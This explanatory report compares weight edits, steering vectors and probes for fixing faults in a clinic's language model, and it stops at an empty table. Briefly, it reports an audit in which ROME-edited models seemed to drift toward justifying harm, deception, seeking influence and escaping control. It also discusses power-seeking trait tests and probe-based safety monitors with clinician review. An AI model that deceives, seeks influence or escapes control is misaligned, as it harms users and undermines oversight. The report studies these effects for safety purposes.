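*W*′*x* = *Wx* + *g*(*x*)*r*, where *g*(*x*) = *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*x* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

The edit therefore adds the same vector, *r*, at every token, with a strength *g*(*x*) that depends on the key. In the example, *r* is (2, 0), and the strength is 1 for the edited key, 0.2 for the common one and 0.8 for the rare one. A rank-one edit is a steering vector whose strength varies with the key, much like the weight change that GPT-6 Astra made to stop a small Qwen model from repeating itself.

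Uniform steering, which has the same strength at every token, is equivalent to a different change. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from a layer that computes *Wx* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Adding a steering vector *s* with strength α gives

*Wx* + *b* + α*s* = *Wx* + (*b* + α*s*).

The result is identical to replacing the bias *b* with *b* + α*s* only if the operator steers every token, including those in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 has no bias in its feed-forward matrices, so the clinic would have to add one.

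A change to *W* alone usually can't reproduce uniform steering. A rank-one change that adds α*s* for every key *x* has the form α*su*ᵀ, where *u* · *x* = 1 for every key. In the example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) require *u* to be (1, 1). But then *u* · *x* is 2 for the key (1, 1), so the edit would steer that input twice as strongly.

Neither formula can reproduce the gated steering that protected ordinary answers in Llama. A gate has to stay at zero for all inputs that need no correction and switch on past a boundary. A rank-one edit can't do this because its strength scales with the key, doubling when the key doubles and changing sign when the key does.

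If the steering vector depends on the input, where it is added also matters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering after a whole block can produce changes that steering immediately after the feed-forward network cannot. A constant vector has the same effect in either place in models such as Qwen and Llama, because the block adds the feed-forward output directly to the residual stream.

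### Whether a safety fault is an editable association

The clinic's outdated dose is a safety fault that suits a rank-one edit, because it concerns a named subject and the right answer is the same in every conversation. The same is true of a wrong telephone number for a poisons helpline.

A rank-one edit doesn't suit the missed emergency about the two-year-old. Parents can describe such an event in thousands of ways, with no shared name, and the right reply depends on the child's age, the medicine and the symptoms together. If the team took its key from "heart tablets" and chose a value that made the model recommend emergency help, the edit would act on any message that produced a similar key, including the question about where to store the tablets and the grandparent's request for a repeat prescription. If a parent wrote only "her little white pills", the key might be so different that the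 edit did almost nothing.

Memorised text lies between these cases because it is specific but has no subject and no replacement answer. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used rank-one edits to stop models from reproducing memorised passages, which could contain private data or dangerous instructions. Each number in a key comes from one neuron and multiplies one fixed vector in *W*. The method finds neurons that raise the score of the passage's next token and changes their vectors so that they lower it. Like ROME, it solves a least-squares problem, in this case to lower one token's score while changing other tokens' scores as little as possible.

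The researchers first used teacher forcing, feeding OLMo-7B the correct text one token at a time, and found 6,831 candidate passages. The model reproduced only 634 of them when it wrote freely from the opening words, so teacher forcing had made this fault, too, look more common than it was. For each passage, they then edited the model separately, making at most five changes to neurons' vectors, and tried to recover the passage by generating 21 outputs in different ways.

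At least one output still closely matched the passage in about 155 of the 634 cases (24.45%). The closest earlier method, REVS, left 32.02% recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes. The edit therefore held up against repeated attempts in about 76% of cases, a higher correction rate than steering achieved on missed hazards, but on a narrower task. The edit blocks one passage after one opening, and Hakimi and colleagues don't claim that it removes the underlying information. If the passage explained how to misuse a drug, a differently worded request might still obtain the instructions, so the clinic would need a monitor too.

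For general tendencies, a change to the weights seems to involve the same trade-off as steering. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors with small trained changes to the weights in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used questions about power-seeking and psychopathic traits, as well as ten concepts from AxBench. Each question came with two answers, one that showed the trait and one that showed its opposite. From the probabilities of the two answers, *p*₁ and *p*₂, they calculated

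preference = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂) and utility = ln((*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)).

Preference measures which of two sensible answers the model leans towards, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them instead of something else. Suppose the answer that shows the trait has probability 0.3 and the other has probability 0.1. Preference is then 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If a stronger intervention changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.7 because the model leans further towards the trait, but utility falls to −1.7 because it is less likely to give either answer.

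Vectors and weight changes produced similarly shaped curves. As the strength increased, preference rose steadily, then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined on either side. The weight changes came from training, so the result may not apply exactly to calculated edits. It still gives the clinic little reason to expect that moving its frankness vector into the weights would reduce the side effects.

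## Unintended effects of weight edits

A rank-one edit should change one fact and leave everything else alone. Pope and colleagues tested this by making ten ROME edits, one after another, to Llama 3 8B. The inserted claims were minor, and several were false. One edit inserted the claim that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Others changed a date of death, a mother's name and the university someone attended.

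The edits worked by the usual measures. The average score on the edited questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and it rose just as much on reworded versions. The edits showed almost no side effects on a yes-or-no personality test, which measures how likely the model is to agree with statements about each of 135 traits, such as an interest in science or a desire for power. These probabilities changed by only about 0.015 on average.

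The changes appeared when the edited model wrote freely. It kept writing about the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, whatever the subject. Given the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unedited model listed their film and television roles, with some errors, while the edited model often described the same people as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and it seemed more likely to justify harm and deception. Testing only the edited facts would miss changes like these.

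### What the audit can prove

Pope and colleagues found these changes with their automated audit, which compares two versions' replies to the same prompts. For each group of related prompts, GPT-5 read 20 replies from each version and described one difference. A Qwen model then tested the description on 200 other replies, half from each version. Without being told which version had produced each reply, it rated from 0 to 100 how well the reply fitted the description of the unedited model. A difference counted as validated if the ratings separated the versions, with false discoveries limited to about 5%.

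On average over three runs, the audit validated differences in 41 of the 135 groups of personality prompts, 37 of 50 groups of Wikipedia openings and 13 of 15 groups of questions about common misconceptions. It validated none in the personality groups for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, which shows that it doesn't always find differences. The fees came to about 10 cents per proposed difference, or $20 for all 200 groups.

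A validated difference shows that the two versions write differently on that kind of prompt and that the description helps to tell them apart, but not that every part of the description is correct. A description that mentions both Albania and a willingness to deceive could pass validation because of Albania alone. The broader themes, including the one about harm, come from GPT-5's summary of the validated descriptions, and the researchers didn't test that summary.

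The evidence for the political drift is much stronger than the evidence for the ethical one. The description of actors as political figures separated the versions with an AUROC of 0.88. Four published examples about seeking influence, escaping control and using deception reached only 0.58 to 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The results also depend on the judge, as only 9 to 19 of the 135 personality groups passed when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the rating, depending on how many replies GPT-5 had read.

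The audit also can't show which edit caused a change. Besides Tirana, the new answers included Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, and one of the edits was about the date of a Soviet missile. Pope and colleagues suspect that the edited facts spilled over into other subjects, and that the questionnaires came from the question format of the edits. A team could test this by making each edit on a separate copy of the model and comparing its effects with those of a random weight change of the same size.

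### Facts that don't reach their consequences

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. If an edit lowers a drug's maximum daily dose from 90 mg to 60 mg, the model's answer for the maximum number of 15 mg tablets a day should drop from six to four, and its answers should flag 20 mg four times a day as too much. If the model gives the new limit but its other answers still allow 80 mg a day, those answers conflict, and staff who check only the limit won't notice.

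*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that Cohen and colleagues (2023) proposed testing for these "ripple effects". For example, if an edit gives a country a new president, the model should give the new president's birthplace when asked where the country's president was born. Later tests also checked reversed facts, which one-way edits such as ROME's don't change.

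An edit that works when the model answers a question can fail when it completes a statement. Gupta and colleagues found that about 70% of the facts they had successfully edited as questions did not appear when the model completed a sentence instead. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. Similarly, a clinic's model could tell a patient the corrected dose when asked but write the old one in a discharge letter.

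In Pope and colleagues' test, the score for one-step consequences rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, and it fell for three of the ten edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness when models answered freely. After a single ROME edit, Qwen3-14B gave the new fact 68% of the time but correctly answered only 5.5% of the questions that depended on it, compared with 1.8% before the edit. When software instead retrieved the new fact and put it in the prompt, the model correctly answered 35% of those questions.

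Models that write out their reasoning can also give the edited answer and then switch to another. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The edited model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, began with "Dagobert", then wrote "Wait, no" and ended with Clovis I, which is neither the edited answer nor the correct one. A test that checked only the first word would have counted the edit as successful.

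A single event, such as the withdrawal of a drug, can change many facts at once. Ren and colleagues split events into separate facts and edited them into Llama 3.1 8B one after another with AlphaEdit, the method designed to leave existing keys unchanged. The model then correctly answered 14% of the questions about those events, up from 7% before the edits. With retrieval, it correctly answered 53%.

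### Sudden collapse and a fault in the software

The first detailed studies of long sequences of edits used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were already old in 2024. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit in four random sets of 1,000 facts, one fact at a time. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly lost earlier edits, changed their answers about similar subjects and got worse at tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

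Somewhere between roughly the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit ruined the model. The model lost nearly all the earlier edits and failed the other tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. The damaging edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit, and it did the same damage when applied first, to an untouched model. MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, lasted for about 1,400 edits in one run, and no single edit ruined the model on its own.

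Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the fatal edits to a fault in ROME's published software. The formula needs one key, *k*, which is the average over several random openings. In two places the software instead used *k*₀, the key from the prompt without any opening:

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*₀)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₀)

Using two different keys in the divisor can bring it close to zero, which can make the edit enormous. With the same key in both places, the divisor is always positive. In the earlier two-number example, *W* is the identity matrix, *C* is diag(4, 1), *k* is (1, 1) and *v* is (3, 1). The correct divisor is 1.25, and the largest number in Δ is 1.6. Now suppose that *k*₀ is (2, −0.4).

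- The divisor is 0.25 × 2 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.1.
- *v* − *Wk*₀ = (1, 1.4)
- Δ = [[2.5, 10], [3.5, 14]]

The faulty edit still maps *k*₀ to exactly (3, 1), so a test on the original prompt would pass. But it moves the value for the rare key (0, 1) by 17.2 instead of 1.6.

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and the sudden collapse did not occur when it made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. After those edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the original software.

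Successive edits still caused gradual damage. When each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, the correct answer was the more probable one in 80.6% of prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed. After 5,000 edits to one copy, the figure was 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper acknowledges that other abilities still decline as edits accumulate. Its main scores also compare only two possible answers. In Yang and colleagues' test, where the model wrote its own answers, even a corrected version of ROME had failed almost completely after 1,000 successive edits.

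One likely reason is that the edited weights keep drifting. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the total size of the numbers in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix. After a sequence of edits, it had grown by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. They propose confining each edit to the dimensions that matter most for the new fact, and report that this preserves over 70% of a model's general abilities. Losing even part of the remaining 30% could be serious for a clinic.

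Keeping the weights close to their original values isn't enough to preserve earlier edits. In 2024 tests on GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer with a strict limit on the size of the change erased earlier edits faster than ROME did.

### Why a small edit might do large damage

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so an edit that is tiny compared with the variation along the former can be huge compared with the variation along the latter.

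To measure this, they ran 100,000 texts through a model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the average. They put the results in a matrix *H* and applied a singular value decomposition, *H* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. This splits the variation into perpendicular directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, each with a singular value σ that reflects its strength. With *n* texts, the typical size of the activations along direction *u*ₖ is σₖ / √*n*. If an edit changes the activations by Δ*h*, it moves them by *c*ₖ = *u*ₖ · Δ*h* along that direction. The relative change is therefore

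*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / σₖ.

A value above 1 means that the edit moves the activations further than they normally vary.

In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was 537.5 and the smallest was about 0.000007. Dividing by √100,000, or about 316, gives typical sizes of 1.7 along the strongest direction and 0.00000002 along the weakest. Moving the activations by 0.001 would be a change of 0.06% along the strongest direction, but about 44,000 times the normal variation along the weakest. With 100 edits, the relative change would be 100 times as large if they all pushed the same way, and typically about 10 times as large if they pushed at random.

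The argument needs three assumptions:

- **Some directions are very weak.** The measurements support this, although in most of the Llama layers tested the activations still used the equivalent of 75% to 80% of the available dimensions.
- **Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation.** This held in many layers for single edits, but less well in an older model with a different design.
- **The main directions stay the same between edits.** With ROME, this soon fails. On a scale where 1 means no change, the match between the ten strongest directions before and after editing was 0.97 after 10 edits and 0.27 after 20.

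Ren and colleagues argue that the third failure makes the real damage worse than their formula predicts.

It is harder to show that weak directions lead to bad answers. Later layers may barely respond to a change of only 0.001. Singular values this small are also close to the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the figure of 44,000 shouldn't be taken literally. Ren and colleagues accept that a large *R* signals a risk of failure, not a certainty. For ROME and MEMIT, higher values of *R* went with worse results, but *R* and the results could both have changed simply because the edits were accumulating. For AlphaEdit, the main analysis found no significant link.

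### How newer models hold up

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Ren and colleagues let the models write their own answers and had a larger model grade the answers. Its grades matched human grades in 96% of 250 checked cases. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the new fact as the edits accumulated.

| Edits made in a row | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
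| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Full dataset | 0% | 0% | 69% |

MEMIT shows why a team can't extrapolate from a good result. It looked stable for 500 edits and had failed completely by 1,000.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model, did no better with ROME. Its average score on new facts, their consequences, reworded questions and unrelated questions was 24.75 out of 100 after single edits and 0.25 after sequential edits. Its average on five mathematics tests fell from 53.5 to 50.7 after 10 edits and to zero after 100.

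AlphaEdit was the most durable of the methods that change weights. After 100 edits with it, the same model still scored 53.1 in mathematics, but its score on unrelated factual questions had fallen from 15.5 to 8. A team that checked for side effects only with a mathematics test would have missed the drop.

AlphaEdit's performance also depends heavily on the model. It scored almost zero on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after sequential edits at both settings tested. Suresh and Hariharan had found it similarly unreliable on Gemma 2 and Phi-3.

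### Retrieval compared with editing

Ren and colleagues compared these methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning, which stores new facts as text, finds the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after the full dataset.

| Type of question | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact (reliability) | 2.70 | 69.49 | 84.40 |
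| New fact, reworded (generalisation) | 2.40 | 55.50 | 75.56 |
| Unrelated fact (locality) | 14.26 | 8.38 | 16.03 |
| Consequence of the new fact (portability) | 3.68 | about 8.6 | 46.41 |

Editing with AlphaEdit reduced the model's score on unrelated facts from 14.26 to 8.38, a loss of about two fifths. On a second dataset, about well-known people and places, the score fell much further, from 30.19 to 1.33.

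Retrieval had the highest average score in every comparison, though it didn't do best on every measure. After single edits to Qwen3-14B, for example, ROME produced the new fact 68% of the time and retrieval 49%. Retrieval can also change answers to unrelated questions, because the software may add irrelevant facts. After sequential edits, only 46% of retrieval's replies to unrelated questions matched the original model's word for word, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit.

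Another method, GRACE, keeps its edits in a separate store and replaces activations only when an input closely matches a stored input. It left every unrelated reply in that check unchanged, but on Llama 3.1 8B it gave the new fact for fewer than 3% of reworded questions. Patients rarely word a question the same way twice, so GRACE would be of little use to the clinic.

Retrieval makes replies slower. With 1,000 stored facts, a short reply took about 1.75 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for a model edited with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit took 14 seconds per edit, or nearly four hours for 1,000 edits, but each edit only has to be made once. The extra second per reply might matter to a service with heavy traffic, but probably not to a patient asking about a dose.

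After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit combined with retrieval averaged 51.2 over the four types of question, lower than the 56.3 for retrieval on an unedited model. If the clinic's software already finds the right guideline, editing the same dose into the weights is more likely to do harm than good. The test favoured retrieval in one respect, because the retrieval store held only the new facts, whereas a hospital's software has to search long and sometimes contradictory documents.

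Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis that others can test, and say that editing "may still prove effective under carefully constrained conditions". Keeping the number of edits low isn't enough to meet that description, though. After ten ROME edits, their Llama model gave only 73% of the new facts, and Pope and colleagues' model drifted towards the subject of Albania after the same number. Even if it edited only a handful of doses, the clinic would need to read what the edited model writes about other subjects and check the calculations that depend on each dose.

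## Internal repairs tested on missed medical emergencies

When a model misses a medical emergency, there is no single stored fact to edit, so repairing the failure inside the model requires changing its activations. In March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested four kinds of internal method for doing this on two models of about 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

The prompt told each model to act as a triage assistant for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged whether each of the 400 cases contained a hazard and what the reply should recommend. The 144 hazards included severe allergic reactions and overdoses in children, as well as 21 privacy problems and 16 cases about taking medicine as prescribed. The marking software searched for set phrases about medical help, so it could count a sensible reply about privacy as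 a miss.

### The four methods

- **Concept steering.** For each case, the researchers overwrote the 20 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 medical concepts most associated with that type of hazard, trying five activation values from 0 to 1.
- **Sparse-autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. The researchers trained one on Qwen's layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 at their average level for hazards Qwen had caught, or at twice that level.
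- **Activation patching.** This usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Here, the researchers instead added a direction at layer 22 that pointed from the average activations for missed hazards to the average for caught ones.
- **Truthfulness vector.** The researchers made the same subtraction at layer 23, where their probe worked best, and tried higher strengths. Despite its name, the vector wasn't built from true and false statements.

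| Method and strength | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness vector, 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
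| Truthfulness vector, 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Random direction, 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Random direction, 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

The first two rows cover only the hazards a physician wrote for the study. Activation patching and the truthfulness vector use the same formula at neighbouring layers, so their similar results count as a single finding.

### How much of this the steering caused

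Some of these changes would probably have happened without steering. Steerling-8B originally caught 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or 36%. If it issued warnings at random at that rate, a second run would catch about 30 of the 85 hazards it had missed and miss about 30 of the 47 it had caught. The results for random concepts are close to these numbers. The study includes no second unsteered run, so much of the apparent effect of concept steering may be ordinary variation between replies.

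Qwen's results have a similar problem because its original replies came from random sampling, while the runs with vectors always used the most likely token. At a strength of 1, both vectors and the random direction corrected 5 to 7 hazards and broke the same number, which the change in sampling alone could explain.

At a strength of 5, the model caught a net 10 more hazards with the truthfulness vector and a net 6 fewer with the random direction, so the choice of direction probably mattered. But the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at 10, the strength that produced the headline result. They also report no separate test cases for the vector, which they built from the same 65 caught and 79 missed hazards that they tried to correct. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models give in when users push back,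 found that a direction for one model had an AUROC of 0.708 on its own examples but only 0.548 on held-out examples.

The marking errors could also have affected the vector. The researchers built it from the original marks, so about half of its "missed" examples were adequate warnings worded differently, and the vector may partly represent a difference in phrasing.

Most importantly, the paper gives no steered results for the 256 harmless cases. Qwen wrongly flagged 40 of them before steering. If the vector added a warning to 24% of the other 216, as it did for the missed hazards, it would cause about 52 new false alarms while catching 15 more hazards. Without the steered results, readers can't tell whether the vector improved Qwen's judgement or only made it more cautious.

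The complete lack of effect from the sparse autoencoder is suspicious. Rebuilding activations from a list of features introduces errors, which would normally change at least a few replies. No replies changed here, even with random features. A software fault that kept the altered activations from reaching the model would give the same result, and the paper reports no check for one, such as raising the strength until the text became garbled.

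The autoencoder was also poor. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active for each token, compared with 100 in a published autoencoder for the newer Qwen3-8B. The clinic can therefore learn little from this result about what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

### The size of the gap

The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison than the claimed gap of 53 percentage points between AUROC and detection rate. The probe was right in 385 of the 400 cases (96.25%), while Qwen's replies were right in 281 (70%).

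Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. Qwen's replies caught 45% under the original marking rule and 73% under the better one. The probe's detection rate was therefore 45 to 55 percentage points higher than that of the replies under the first rule and 17 to 27 points higher under the second.

That gap doesn't show that Qwen recognised the danger and failed to act on it. At layer 0, where activations reflect little more than which words appear, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 and was right in 382 cases, only three fewer than at its best layer. The probe may have been detecting vocabulary or the difference between invented and real messages. Basu and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that only counts words, a control that *Why2Speak* (2026) applies to all its probes.

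### Why the signal might not reach the reply

Basu and colleagues give a different explanation for each method, and the one for concept steering is well supported. Nearly all of Steerling's concept activations (99.92%) were below 0.01. The steered concepts had an average activation of 0.053 for caught hazards and 0.051 for missed ones, so they hardly distinguished the two.

For the autoencoder, the researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change at layer 14. That is possible, but they didn't measure those layers, and a software fault would explain the result equally well.

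They also argue that Qwen spreads information about hazards over many activations instead of representing it as likely words. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's readout step to earlier layers to show which tokens rank highest there. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top, even for hazards that Qwen caught. But they read the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. A good reply might well begin with "This" or "Based", so the low ranks of emergency words are weak evidence for their claim.

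The last explanation, that one direction captures only part of what separates a good reply from a bad one, is plausible. A simpler difference is that the probe read an average over every input token, while the steering changed only the last token at each step.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise emergencies in 60 other cases, using autoencoder features from three newer models. The probes' AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 on the case description. At the last token before the answer, it fell to about 0.8 in Gemma 3 12B and to about 0.5, no better than guessing, in Qwen3-8B. The signal that a probe finds in the patient's message may therefore be much weaker when the model starts its answer. These figures are imprecise because there were only 60 cases, but the fall was statistically significant in both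 models.

Another possibility is that the model can rank cases by urgency but sets its threshold for a warning too high. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, after other researchers found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only about 48% of emergencies. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked the cases well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99.

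Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. This repair needs only a sentence in the prompt, but the evidence for it is limited because the main test's 64 emergencies appear to be 16 variations on each of four cases. On a larger set that also counted less clear-cut cases as emergencies, AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94. Such instructions also had little effect on GPT-5-mini when its step-by-step reasoning was off, so they might not work on a small model like Qwen 2.5 7B. Basu and colleagues tried a safety reminder in the prompt on Steerling-8B but describe no such test on Qwen.

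### Related results

No one appears to have repeated the trial on the same cases, but several groups have found similar gaps. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors and found no relationship between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (correlation −0.002). It estimates that 88% of the steering signal overlapped with activations the model needed for the task, so stronger steering would also disrupt the task. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried steering and switching off autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B, which changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

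Larger models may have the same problem. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models of 20 to 70 billion parameters play games with hidden information. Probes gave more accurate readings of facts such as an opponent's strategy than the models' own reports did, but steering the activations towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on the models' moves.

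*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an exception. It built a direction for correct answers from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Applying the direction changed the share of correct answers by at least 4 percentage points in all six models tested, a reliable but small effect. A random direction had no significant effect in the one model for which the paper details that control. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had already described a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that best predict a behaviour aren't the ones that best change it. In its tests of autoencoders, probes and the logit lens, changing activations often made the text less coherent and worked less well than a prompt.

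### Tendencies and judgements

Steering worked much better for making Llama honest than for getting Qwen to catch hazards it had missed. One reason may be that the same adjustment toward honesty suits every input, whereas in triage the model needs to warn in some cases and reassure in others.

Suppose a model gives each message a score and issues a warning if the score is above 0. Three emergencies score 1, −1 and −3, and three harmless messages score −0.5, −2 and −4. If a steering vector adds 1.5 to every score, the model catches a second emergency but also raises its first false alarm. Catching the third emergency requires adding more than 3, which causes two false alarms. Adding the same amount to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so it can't improve how the model ranks the messages.

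If the model already ranks cases well, as Yamin and colleagues found, lowering the threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the repair has to push different messages in different directions, which requires a way to tell them apart. A probe could do that, but software could then act on the probe's score without steering the model.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) show both situations in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. A question counted as needing the tool if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, on 27% to 54% of arithmetic questions and 31% to 42% of factual ones.

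Probes could often detect both whether the model needed the tool and whether it was about to call it. Near the output, however, the directions representing these two things were almost perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, their cosine similarity at the last token and layer was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for factual questions. Pushing the activations towards "tool needed" would therefore barely move them towards "call the tool".

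Steering along the direction for calling the tool reversed 66% to 100% of the wrong choices, but the researchers already knew which choices were wrong and which way to push each one. The result shows that the decision to call a tool is easy to change, but it doesn't show that steering can correct wrong choices unless someone identifies them first.

A second experiment used the probe for need to control tool calls on questions held back from training. If the probe indicated that the model needed the tool, the software forced the token that starts a tool call. Otherwise, the software blocked that token. The middle column below gives the share of wrong choices for a model that never calls a tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

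| Model and questions | Wrong choices, unrepaired | Wrong if it never calls a tool | Wrong when the probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 38% | 41% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 29% | 28% | 16% |

On arithmetic, Qwen's main problem was using the calculator too readily, so a fixed rule would have removed most of its errors. Llama often used the calculator when it didn't need to and often failed to use it when it should have, so no fixed rule would have helped much, but deciding separately for each question did.

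The clinic can't copy this method exactly, because no single token turns a reassuring reply into good emergency advice. But the clinic can still use the probe's output to decide what happens to the message.

### Sending cases to a clinician

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent safety monitor that flags cases for a person to review. The clinic could have a clinician read every message that the probe flags as hazardous but the model answers without a warning.

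Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a day and 60 of them describe a hazard, the same share as in the study's real messages. The model warns about 45% of hazards. The probe detects 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 6% of the other messages, which are close to the worst rates consistent with its accuracy in the study. A clinician who sees a real hazard handles it correctly 90% of the time.

1. The model's own replies warn about 27 hazards and miss 33.
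2. The probe flags about 30 of those 33.
3. It also flags about 56 of the 940 harmless messages.
4. The clinician reads up to 86 messages and handles 27 more hazards correctly.

In total, 54 of the 60 patients with a hazard get the right response. With the best steering vector, about 33 would. At two minutes a message, the review takes just under three hours a day.

This assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model also misses all six hazards that the probe misses, the total falls to 51. The probe's detection and false-alarm rates on real messages matter more, but the study had only 12 real hazards and doesn't report the probe's results on them separately. If the detection rate were 75% and the false-alarm rate 20%, the system would handle about 49 hazards correctly, but the clinician would have to spend about seven hours reading more than 210 messages.

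The clinic also has to decide how high the probe's score must be before a message goes to a clinician. If a missed hazard is *R* times as costly as an unnecessary review, Yamin and colleagues' rule is to send the message when the probability of a hazard exceeds

1 / (1 + *R*).

With *R* = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. But the probe's score isn't that probability if hazards were more common in its training data than in real traffic. They made up 36% of the study's cases but only 6% of the real messages. Converting both shares to odds gives a correction:

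real odds = probe's odds × (12/188) / (144/256) ≈ probe's odds × 0.11

A score of 0.5, or odds of 1, then means a real probability of about 10%. The 9% threshold is a score of about 0.47, so setting the score threshold at 0.09 would send the clinician many more harmless messages than intended. The correction assumes that invented and real hazards look alike to the probe, which may not be true. For the models' own probabilities, Yamin and colleagues suggest a safer method of choosing the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on a sample of locally reviewed cases. The clinic could do the same with its probe's scores.

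The clinician's 90% is also an assumption. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. The clinicians who received the guidance didn't reliably catch the remaining failures. The clinic could therefore show the clinician the parent's message before the model's reassuring reply, and occasionally add known emergencies to the queue to measure how many the clinician catches.

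## How long repairs last

Suppose the clinic installs its probe, has a clinician read the flagged messages and gets good results for a month. Those results come from one version of the model, run in one way, on one sample of messages. The clinic can't retrain the model, but all three can change. Patients bring new problems, staff rewrite the system prompt, the IT department moves to cheaper hardware, another team adds an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights), or the supplier releases a new version.

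| What changes | Monitor | Probe | Steering vector | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
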